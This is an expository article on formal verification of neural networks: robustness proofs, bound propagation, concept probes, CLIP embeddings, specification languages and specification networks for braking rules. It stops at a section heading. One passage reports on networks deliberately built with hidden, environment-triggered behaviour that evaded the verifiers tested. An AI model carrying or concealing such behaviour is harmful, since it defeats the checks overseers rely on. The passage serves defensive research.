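# Verifying Properties of Concepts and Their Relations in the Internal Representations of Foundation Models

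## What neural network verification proves, and how networks represent concepts

In neural network verification, a field of computer science, researchers prove mathematical statements about trained neural networks. A proof covers every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one, whereas ordinary testing runs the network on a finite list of inputs and counts the errors. The field's methods come from software verification, and it focuses mainly on networks whose mistakes could hurt people, such as those in vehicles and aircraft.

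Most proofs to date concern small changes to a single input. Newer research tries to prove statements that are meaningful to people, such as "if a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle, the model outputs brake". No single pixel represents a pedestrian, so researchers read the concept from the network's internal activity, often using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. This work combines verification with interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

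### Pointwise robustness

Software engineers can sometimes prove that a program computes exactly the function they intended. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) explains that this is impossible for image recognition because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, which is why people train networks to do it. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, of which robustness is the most studied.

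A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, written $\operatorname{argmax} f(x)$. Fix one input $x$ and a small distance $\varepsilon$. The network is pointwise robust at $x$ if

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad \operatorname{argmax} f(x') = \operatorname{argmax} f(x).$$

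Many papers call this local robustness. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker can change every pixel at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

High accuracy does not guarantee local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 99.47% accuracy and differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 0.007$, a verifier could certify robustness for 54.3% of the test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. A certificate therefore applies only to one set of trained weights, and it may not hold after the same design is retrained on the same data.

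Suppose a verifier proves that a vehicle's network is robust at a photograph of a stop sign, which the network classifies correctly. The proof shows that faint sensor noise in that photograph won't change the classification. It doesn't cover a photograph of another stop sign, taken in the rain on a different street, because most of that image's pixels differ from the first's by far more than $\varepsilon$. It also may not cover the original sign with a sticker on it, since the sticker changes a few pixels a great deal. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) argues more generally that small neighbourhoods around reference images are too restrictive to cover unseen test images.

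The proof also does not show why the network outputs "stop sign". The network may have learned the red octagon, or it may have learned the kind of street corner where stop signs stood in its training data. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, lists background correlations and co-occurring objects among the well-known shortcuts, which support high accuracy until the correlation changes. A network that relies on the street corner can be robust at $x$, because the corner is still in the image after tiny pixel changes. The formula compares the network's predictions with each other, not with the correct label, so a network that mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign passes as long as it makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

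A safety engineer would like to prove that a self-driving car decelerates whenever a stop sign appears in front of it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that writing this as a constraint on pixels would mean describing the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs. Anyone who could write such a constraint could use it to detect stop signs without machine learning.

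### How a verifier works

Most verification problems have the same form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as

$$\text{for all } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

$P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ a condition on the output. For robustness, $P$ requires $x$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the chosen image and $Q$ requires the class to stay the same. The verifier negates the statement and searches for a counterexample, an $x$ that satisfies $P$ but whose output $f(x)$ violates $Q$. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

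A toy network makes the two main methods concrete. Let

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 2x+1) - 2x,$$

and let the claim be that $g(x) > 0$ for every $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The term $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks: it passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero.

One method gives the negated claim, $g(x) \le 0$, to a constraint solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver considers the ReLU's two states separately. If $2x+1$ is negative, then $g(x) = -2x$ with $x$ below $-\tfrac12$, so $g(x)$ exceeds 1. If $2x+1$ is zero or more, then $g(x) = 2x + 1 - 2x = 1$. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the claim is proved. However, a network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and these solvers become much slower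 as networks grow.

The other method, bound propagation, passes ranges of values forward through the layers. With $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, the quantity $2x+1$ lies between $-1$ and $3$, so the ReLU outputs a value between $0$ and $3$. Since $-2x$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, the sum lies between $-2$ and $5$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The true values run only from $1$ to $2$, and the bounds are wider because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$.

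Current tools keep that dependence by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual method. If a neuron's input $z$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the upper line joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$, where the tool may choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the toy case, $\alpha = 1$ gives $\max(0, 2x+1) \ge 2x+1$, which proves $g(x) \ge 1$ without a case split.

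In a deep network, the slack between the lines and the true curve builds up from layer to layer, so the final bounds may again be too loose. Verifiers then use branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. They split the problem into pieces, either by dividing the set of inputs or by fixing a troublesome neuron as on or off, and compute new bounds for each piece. The search ends when the bounds prove the property for every piece or when one piece yields a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won the field's annual contest again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network in that contest had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a current language model.

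### Soundness, completeness and timeouts

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the interval calculation above illustrates. Exact solvers and branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time.

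Users limit how long a verifier can run. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. A timeout doesn't show whether the property holds. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per image, so their 54.3% is the share that the tool could prove in that time, and some of the remaining images may also be robust. Some entrants gave up soundness. One contest tool, SobolBox, estimates a network's output range from samples, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

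Even a sound proof is normally about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Actual hardware rounds its results, so the order of additions can change the sum. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular hardware or software environment triggers. None of the verifiers they tested detected it. These networks were designed to be malicious, and accidental differences will usually be much smaller, but a proof about the mathematical model does not automatically apply to the program that runs on real hardware.

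### Latent space and CLIP

A deep network transforms its input layer by layer, and one can cut it in two at any layer. The part before the cut is the encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a vector $z$ of activations. The part after it is the head, which turns $z$ into the output:

$$z = f_{\text{enc}}(x), \qquad f(x) = f_{\text{head}}(z).$$

The latent space at a layer is the space of all activation vectors at that layer. In a typical image classifier, the encoder extracts visual features and the head picks the class from them. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses this division to state properties of image classifiers in terms of concepts.

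To compare two latent vectors $a$ and $b$, researchers often use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors make no difference.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model that relies on this measure. Its image encoder and text encoder map into the same latent space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, with their accompanying text, to predict which caption belonged to which image. Training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones. A user can then classify an image without further training by writing one caption per class, such as "An image of a truck", and picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's vector.

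The same procedure works for concepts that are not classes. Mangal and colleagues write several captions that mention a concept, such as wheels, and average their text vectors to get a concept vector $u$. The strength of "wheels" in an image is then the cosine similarity between $u$ and the image's vector. This requires no hand-labeled images. However, CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate cones of the shared space, a known "modality gap" that *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) has to correct for. A single similarity score is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing two concepts' scores on the same image is more informative, for instance checking whether a picture of a truck scores higher on wheels than on ears.

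That comparison has a simple geometry. If $v$ is the vector for ears, the length of $z$ cancels from both sides and

$$\cos(z, u) > \cos(z, v) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad z \cdot \left(\frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{v}{\|v\|}\right) > 0.$$

The vectors that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

### Linear probes and the linear representation hypothesis

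Most networks have no text encoder to supply concept vectors. The standard alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. Researchers collect inputs with and without the concept, record each input's latent vector $z$, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot z + b > 0$ exactly when the input contains the concept. The probe again defines a half-space, and $w$ is the concept's direction.

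This works only if the network arranges its activations suitably. The assumption that it does is the linear representation hypothesis, an empirical claim with known exceptions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some that way. Counterexamples to the strong version include two language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and several others that place numbers along a spiral when they add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for language models built on the transformer, today's dominant architecture, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding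 AI from the Inside*, consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

Relations between things are among the concepts that models may not represent linearly. In two language models that Lee and colleagues cover, a linear map leads from a country to its capital, but researchers found no such map from a company to its chief executive. A relation is more likely to be linear when its two members often appear together in the training data, but it is not known whether this frequency is the cause.

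How well a linear probe works also depends on how researchers define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same squares as "my piece" and "your piece". Lee and colleagues conclude that one can test the hypothesis only for a specific combination of model, layer, feature and dataset. For verification, this means that a good pedestrian direction in one model is no evidence that another model has one.

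An accurate probe may also have found something the network never uses. Barez and colleagues give the reasons: the probe may have latched onto a correlate of the concept, or later layers may ignore the information. Researchers can check for the first problem, in part, by training a second probe on random labels. If that one does nearly as well, the original accuracy means little. For the second they can remove the concept's direction from the activations,

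$$\tilde{z} = z - \frac{z \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the output changes. A clear change is evidence that the network relies on the information. No change settles little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### The four parts of a semantic claim

Any claim that a network satisfies a meaningful property has four parts. The first is the property itself, here that the network outputs "brake" whenever a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle. This property contains a concept, "pedestrian", and a relation, "in front of", between two objects whose order matters.

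The concept representation map assigns each concept a strength for a given input. It might use a CLIP caption vector, a probe or a separately trained network. Mangal and colleagues' definition allows any such function, so "pedestrian" in the proof means whatever the chosen function detects. If the function misses people in wheelchairs, even a correct proof about pedestrians can leave them out.

The claim also needs an input scope $B$, the set of inputs for which the property must hold. Mangal and colleagues let $B$ be the whole input space, a region of it or a finite set of test images. Ideally, $B$ would cover every scene the car will meet, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that such a set usually has no precise mathematical definition.

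Finally, the checking procedure depends on the size of $B$. If $B$ is a finite set of images, running the network on each one is enough, which amounts to ordinary testing against a logical formula. If $B$ contains infinitely many inputs, only a sound verifier can establish the property, and it may run out of time before doing so.

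## Writing the property: from single concepts to relations between objects

Mangal and colleagues join the four parts of a semantic claim in one definition. A model $f$ satisfies a property $e$, relative to a concept representation map $rep$ and an input scope $B$, if $e$ is true for every input in $B$:

$$(f, rep, B) \models e \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{for all } x \in B: \; e \text{ is true of } f,\ x \text{ and } rep.$$

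The map appears next to the model on the left-hand side, so changing the map changes the claim, even if the wording of the property stays the same. Suppose the property is "if there is a pedestrian, the model outputs brake," the map misses people in wheelchairs, and the network fails to brake for one. The "if" part is false under this map, so the implication is true and the image passes. Under a map that detects people in wheelchairs, the same image is a counterexample. A poor map can therefore make the property easier to prove. In the extreme case, a map that never detects a pedestrian makes the property true of every network, including one that never brakes.

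The choice of what $e$ may contain is separate. Stating the braking rule closer to what an engineer means requires a more expressive logic, and each increase in expressiveness requires more from the model.

### One-place concepts

The simplest version treats the whole image $x$ as the only object:

$$\text{pedestrian}(x) \Rightarrow \text{brake}(x).$$

Here $\text{brake}(x)$ is true when "brake" is the highest-scoring output. "And", "or" and "not" can combine any number of such predicates. Checking the result requires only a yes or no from the model for each concept, which a linear probe provides.

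This rule is too strict, because the car would have to stop for anyone on the pavement. An engineer might add a second concept, "something is in front", and require braking only when both are true. In one scene, a pedestrian stands in front of the car and a van is parked at the side. In another, the van is in front and the pedestrian is at the side. Both scenes contain a pedestrian, a van, something in front and something at the side. Since these four concepts have the same values in both scenes, so does any Boolean combination of them, and none can tell the scenes apart. The concepts lack binding, the information about which attribute belongs to which object.

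One way to express a relation is to make "pedestrian in front of the vehicle" a single concept with its own caption or probe. Mangal and colleagues mention this option for CLIP, with "wheels and metallic" as their example. The formula becomes shorter, but the logic treats the phrase as one indivisible symbol, so we can't infer from it that a pedestrian is present. The map must also capture the relation itself, and whether a shared image-text embedding encodes relations at all is an empirical question.

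### Comparisons of strength

Most maps return a number, and turning it into a yes or no requires a threshold. Con_spec, the specification language of Mangal and colleagues, avoids thresholds by comparing two concepts on the same image:

$$rep(\text{pedestrian})(x) > rep(\text{empty road})(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{brake}(x).$$

The comparison can also be the conclusion. For example, "If the model outputs brake, then pedestrian is stronger than empty road" tests whether the network brakes for the right reason.

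Comparing two concepts requires the model to give them scores on a common scale. Even then, a higher score doesn't establish that the concept is present. A photograph of a desert gets scores for both "pedestrian" and "lighthouse", and one will be higher even if the photograph shows neither.

Con_spec also uses comparisons to define presence. An image has a concept if that concept outscores every other concept on a list. If the list contains both "metallic" and "wheels", no image can have both, because each would have to outscore the other. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually restrict the list to concepts that are irrelevant to the image. Someone has to choose the list before the proof starts, and a different list can change the verdict.

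### Relations between two objects

To distinguish a pedestrian in front of a van from a van in front of a pedestrian, the property needs a predicate with two arguments, $\text{inFront}(p, v)$, where $p$ is the pedestrian and $v$ is the van. The order matters because $\text{inFront}(v, p)$ means that the van is in front. The arguments are now objects in the scene instead of whole images.

A relation between objects is easy to write as a property when the network's inputs are measurements. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, uses a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid an intruder. As Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, the network receives five numbers for the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. One property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network won't advise "clear of conflict". This is written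 for a verifier as intervals on the five numbers and a condition on the output. Existing tools can check this relation between the two aircraft because each number has a fixed physical meaning and there is always exactly one intruder.

A camera image has no such structure, so a detector usually has to find the objects. If it returns a box around each one, with left edge $l$ and right edge $r$, then $\text{leftOf}(a, b)$ can mean $r_a < l_b$, a linear inequality. "In front of" is harder because it depends on depth, which a flat box doesn't contain. In both cases the claim is about the detected boxes, so how well it describes the actual objects depends on the detector's accuracy.

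*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this step fails. The system takes a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model extracts the object and the operation, a detector draws a box around the beak in a given photograph, and a generator writes a query about changes to the pixels in that box. On bird photographs, the language models extracted the right object in 85 to 98% of cases, but the best single detector setting located it in only 55%. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but a user would have to know which one to trust. The system therefore asks a person to approve the box before it runs the verifier.

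One of the test sentences refers to a "purple thorn in the bottom" of the picture. The detector uses the words "in the bottom" to choose a box, and the verifier then receives only the box's pixel coordinates. The verifier checks ordinary local robustness restricted to one region of one image, so the property it proves doesn't include the spatial relation in the sentence.

### Quantifiers over objects

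Streets contain more than one pedestrian. Let $O(x)$ be the set of objects in the scene. The rule becomes

$$\text{for all } p \in O(x): \quad \text{pedestrian}(p) \wedge \text{inFront}(p, v) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{brake}(x).$$

Since $\text{brake}(x)$ doesn't depend on $p$, this is the same as "if at least one pedestrian is in front, brake". This simplification doesn't apply when the conclusion also refers to each object, as in "for every pedestrian in front of the vehicle, the planned stopping point lies before that pedestrian".

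The model must now supply $O(x)$, which a single embedding vector doesn't provide. CLIP's image vector has the same number of entries for an empty street as for a crowd, and no entry is reserved for a particular pedestrian. A probe on that vector can detect whether the image contains a pedestrian, but it can't list the pedestrians so that a formula can be applied to each one. The list has to come from a detector, or from a network designed to keep a separate vector for each object. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that person is not in $O(x)$, and the proof still succeeds even though the formula places no requirement on how the car treats them.

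Verification also requires knowing the number of objects in advance. The compiler for Vehicle, a specification language covered at the end of this section, expands "for all $i$" over three positions into three statements joined by "and". The same approach would work for a network with ten object slots, although a property of every ordered pair of different objects would expand into 90 statements. "For every pedestrian there is a free lane" can become a finite combination of "and" and "or" in the same way, but someone still has to decide what the car should do when there are more than ten objects.

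A scene graph is a more natural format for such properties. Its nodes are objects and its labelled edges are relations, as in "pedestrian crossing road". In *NeuroStrata*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose building autonomous vehicles around such graphs, with rules such as "pedestrians and vehicles do not overlap in space". They would use theorem provers for the programs that work on the graph. They plan to rely mainly on testing, runtime monitors and analysis of how errors spread for the lower layers, which turn sensor data into the graph. A proof about the graph would therefore not cover perception, the step most likely to miss a pedestrian.

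### Order in time

A realistic braking rule has a deadline, such as requiring the model to output "brake" within three frames whenever a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle. Temporal logic adds operators for "always" and "eventually" to express such rules. The model must supply a sequence of inputs. If the formula follows one pedestrian, the model must also match that person from frame to frame.

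In an early experiment, Zheng and colleagues turned descriptions of videos into temporal formulas about changing scene graphs. They trained a network to predict graphs that agreed with the formulas, and it did better than existing methods on three video datasets. This is evidence that such formulas are useful for training, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies them.

If a property has a fixed deadline, a verifier can in principle use one copy of the network per frame and treat the whole sequence as one large input. The property "the car never leaves the road" has no deadline, so no fixed number of copies is enough, and the proof needs mathematical induction.

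### Two meanings of "relational property"

Verification researchers also use "relational" for a property that compares two runs of a network. For example, "if packet loss rises, the sending rate must not rise" relates the network's outputs on two different inputs and involves no objects. In contrast, $\text{inFront}(p, v)$ relates two objects within one scene and can be tested with a single run. Some properties are relational in both senses, such as "swapping the positions of two pedestrians does not change the decision". However, a tool that can compare two runs can't necessarily handle spatial relations, and a paper on "relational verification" may not involve scenes.

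Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, checked two-run properties of networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. These networks control video streaming, wireless resources and internet congestion. If $\pi(x)$ is the action that the network chooses in state $x$, the properties have the form

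$$\text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all allowed changes } s: \quad c\big(\pi(x), \pi(x+s)\big) \le d,$$

where $c$ compares the two actions and $d$ is a tolerance. For robustness, $c$ is the absolute difference and every component of $s$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For the packet-loss rule, $c$ is $\pi(x+s) - \pi(x)$ and only the loss measurement may increase. In pointwise robustness $x$ is one fixed input. Here it ranges over the whole operating region $X$, so engineers don't have to pick individual states to check. That matters in reinforcement learning, where there is no labelled dataset of correct actions to pick from.

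To check such a property, the tool diffRL makes two copies of the network with the same weights. One copy receives $x$ and the other $x + s$, and a solver searches for values of $x$ and $s$ that break the rule. diffRL splits this search into a finite number of smaller problems, each comparing particular output neurons of the two copies. The streaming network Pensieve, for example, chooses among six bitrates, so the second copy can choose a higher bitrate than the first in only 15 ways.

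The verifier must keep the copies linked during the calculation, as the toy network $g(x) = \max(0, 2x+1) - 2x$ from the previous section shows. Its output falls from 2 to 1 as $x$ goes from $-1$ to $-\tfrac12$ and then stays at 1, so increasing $x$ never increases the output. A verifier that bounds each copy separately can establish only that both outputs lie between 1 and 2. These bounds do not rule out the second output exceeding the first by 1. To prove the property, the verifier must use the fact that the second input is the first plus $s$.

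### From graded scores to truth values

A detector might report "pedestrian" with confidence 0.8 and "in front" with confidence 0.7. The braking rule needs a truth value for both together. Fuzzy logics, which allow truth values between 0 and 1, offer several formulas for "and":

| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | With 0.8 and 0.7 | Above 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | 0.7 | yes |
| Product | $a \cdot b$ | 0.56 | yes |
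| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ | 0.5 | no |

Suppose the rule applies when the combined value exceeds 0.55, and the network doesn't brake. For the same image and confidences, the network violates the rule under Gödel or product logic but satisfies it under Łukasiewicz logic, because there the condition is false.

If the confidences were accurate probabilities, the product would be the probability that both concepts are true when they are independent. The Gödel value would be the highest possible probability that both are true, and the Łukasiewicz value the lowest. Gödel is the cautious choice for a condition that triggers braking, because it triggers the rule most often, while Łukasiewicz is more cautious when the network has to make the conjunction true.

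The differences grow when a formula covers many objects, since "for all" acts like a long chain of "and". With twenty objects at 0.95 each, the Gödel value is 0.95, the product is about 0.36 and the Łukasiewicz value is 0. Komendantskaya (2025) reports in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that, among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel logic has a sound and complete extension to quantifiers, meaning that its rules prove all the valid formulas and no others.

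Gödel logic is less convenient for training, where these logics are mostly used to turn a property into a penalty that the network learns to reduce. It scores a conjunction by its lowest part, so when the parts score 0.7 and 0.8, raising the 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the penalty unchanged. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to every part of a conjunction among the properties that researchers want from such a logic, and cites proofs that no logic has all of them.

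The choice also affects how hard the property is to verify. With a threshold $t$, the Gödel condition is $a > t$ and $b > t$, and the Łukasiewicz condition is $a + b > 1 + t$. Both are linear in the scores, but the product condition $ab > t$ is not, which rules out many solvers. Applying the threshold to each score and then using ordinary "and" gives the same result as Gödel logic. The statement of the property should specify which rule is used.

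### What VNN-LIB can express

Most verifiers take problems written in VNN-LIB, a standard text format. Version 1.0 could only constrain the inputs and outputs of one network. It had no variables for hidden neurons, and it needed special tooling to express properties that relate two runs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness for a single small image can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in this format.

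The current version of the VNN-LIB standard is 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced on December 14, 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and variables for hidden layers. A user can name a hidden layer, call its activations $Z$, and require $w \cdot Z + b > 0$, which is a linear probe's condition for a concept. The user can also declare a second network "equal to" the first. The solver can then reuse bounds from one copy for the other, which makes two-run properties much faster to check.

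Users can't write quantifiers in this format, so they have to negate the property by hand. For the braking rule, the query describes a violation, in which the pedestrian probe is positive and "brake" is not the top output. The format also has no objects, relations or time steps, so a person or another program must first translate them into arithmetic on a fixed set of variables.

Even if a property can be written in VNN-LIB, there may be no available tool that can check it. Developers can adopt version 2.0 without supporting multiple networks, hidden layers or non-linear arithmetic. Each verifier reports what it accepts through a standard command, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports so users can search for a suitable tool.

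### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Engineers think in metres and seconds, while a network computes with rescaled numbers that have no units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the difficulty of connecting proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the network's numbers the "embedding gap". In their language, also called Vehicle, users write a property in the problem's own terms and define the function that converts those terms into network inputs. A compiler then produces the low-level queries.

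Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and an imprecise position sensor. A small network receives the current sensor reading $p$ and the previous one $q$, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in velocity $y$. The required property is

$$|p| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |q| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |y + 2p - q| < 1.25.$$

The network was trained on inputs between 0 and 1, so the specification includes the conversion $x = (p + 4)/8$. The compiler turns the limits of $-3.25$ and $3.25$ metres into 0.09375 and 0.90625. It then writes two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each way of breaking the bound on the output. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

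This property covers only a single step. The researchers also used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to prove by induction that a car whose controller has the property never leaves the road, provided the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. They describe the scenario as a toy, but a theorem about a car staying on a road is much closer to what a safety engineer wants than a statement about a network's output.

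Vehicle can prove only properties that its underlying verifier can handle. The user manual page *Verifying a specification* lists two main restrictions. Quantified variables must appear linearly, so $x \cdot x > 2$ is not allowed. Properties also can't alternate "for all" and "there exists" over infinite sets, which excludes "for every output $y$ there is an input $x$ with $f(x) = y$". "In every traffic situation there is a safe steering angle" has the same form. Vehicle can run only Marabou directly, although it can also write VNN-LIB queries. It currently accepts only networks with one input and one output, so it doesn't yet use all the features of VNN-LIB 2.0.

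Converting meanings into numbers can also create inputs that have no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that a network receives as 0 or 1. Restricting the input to these two values adds a case split, and many splits make verification very slow. Users therefore often allow the whole range from 0 to 1, and the verifier may then return a counterexample with the value 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

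The car example works because a one-line formula converts metres to network inputs. No such formula exists for pedestrians or stop signs in a camera image, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is not easy to apply to computer vision or language. A concept representation map avoids the need for a formula, but the map is often itself a trained network, which the verifier then has to analyse too.

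## Defining concepts with other networks and adding a logical layer

If no formula converts "stop sign" into pixel values, a second trained network can take the formula's place. Xie and colleagues brought this idea to verification in 2022 and called the second network a specification network. In their example, the network under test, $f$, receives a picture from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The specification network $g$ receives the same picture and outputs "yes" when it detects a stop sign. The requirement becomes

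$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Here $g$ is the concept representation map. The verifier has the weights of both networks, so it can in principle prove the rule for infinitely many pictures.

### The Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language

Xie and colleagues wrote such rules in a small language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language or NESAL. Every property has the form

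$$\{\varphi_{\text{pre}}\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow h_1(x_1) \,\wedge\, \dots \,\wedge\, y_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x_\ell) \quad \{\varphi_{\text{post}}\},$$

where each $h_i$ is either the network under test or a specification network. If the inputs satisfy the precondition $\varphi_{\text{pre}}$, then the inputs and outputs together must satisfy the postcondition $\varphi_{\text{post}}$. For the stop sign, the precondition is $x_1 = x_2$, meaning that both networks receive the same picture, and the postcondition is "if $y_2$ is yes, then $y_1$ is decelerate". The language has no quantifiers over objects in a scene. "A pedestrian is in front of the van" fits only if someone trains a specification network for the whole phrase.

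To check a property, the tool turns every neuron into an equation. A ReLU neuron $v$ that receives the values $X_u$ with weights $w_{uv}$ becomes

$$X_v = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_u w_{uv} X_u\Big).$$

The tool collects the equations of all the networks, adds the precondition and the negated postcondition, and uses a constraint solver to search for values that satisfy all of these at once. Such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds. The solver processes everything as a single list of equations, regardless of which neurons belong to which network.

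A toy example shows why the shared input matters. Suppose a picture is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, its redness. The specification network computes $u = \max(0, x - 0.6)$ and detects a sign when $u > 0$. The tested network computes $v = \max(0, 2x - 0.8)$ and brakes when $v > 0.3$. A counterexample is a picture with $u > 0$ and $v \le 0.3$. But $u > 0$ requires $x > 0.6$, which makes $v$ greater than 0.4, so no counterexample exists. A verifier that bounded the two networks separately would find only that $u$ lies between 0 and 0.4 and $v$ between 0 and 1.2, so it could not rule out a counterexample.

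If the specification network were $u = \max(0, x - 1)$, it would never detect a sign, so the rule would be vacuously true for any $f$.

The second network also increases the computation needed for verification. If it is as large as the tested network, it doubles the number of ReLU neurons, which can square the number of cases the solver has to check.

### What the first experiments proved

Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the solver Marabou. They extended its input language to several networks and added bookkeeping to track which variable belongs to which network, without substantial changes to the solver's core. They then tested small networks on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The tests covered three properties:

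| Property | Data | Hidden neurons in $f$ | Hidden neurons in $g$ | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If $g$ detects a class, $f$ outputs that class | Digits | 30 | 30 | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| | Signs | 36 | 15 | 50 | Proved |
| If the input resembles the training data, $f$ is confident in its output | Digits | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| | Signs | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
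| $f$ and $g$ give nearly the same outputs | Digits | 60 | 60 | 50 | Counterexamples |
| | Signs | 105 | 105 | 50 | Counterexamples |

The prototype ran on a computer with 8 GB of memory, and only one benchmark reached the 30-minute limit. It proved 50 of the 2,200 properties, all in the second row of the table, and even these probably hold only vacuously. In the conference version of their paper, Xie and colleagues write that they believe the low resolution kept the specification network from detecting the correct class, which made the property vacuously true. The solver made no mistake. Running $g$ on a few labelled pictures of signs before the proof would have exposed the problem.

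A less worrying explanation for the counterexamples is that the first and third properties covered every possible array of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to agree on static. Xie and colleagues also did not train their networks to satisfy the properties, and they stress that they were testing whether the approach works, not how far it scales.

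### Later tools

In 2022, verifying a rule about two networks required a modified solver. The usual workaround was to merge the networks into one file before verification, but Roy and colleagues object that the verified file then differs from the files that run in the product. CAISAR, a verification platform described by Cordeiro and colleagues, has its own language for properties of several networks and passes these properties to many solvers. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express such properties, and Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification contest came with a version in this format. The tools could handle most of the new-format benchmarks and fell back on the old format when they encountered a construct they didn't support.

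We can therefore write down the stop-sign rule, and the remaining obstacles are the size of the two networks and the quality of $g$.

### Does the proof inherit the specification network's errors?

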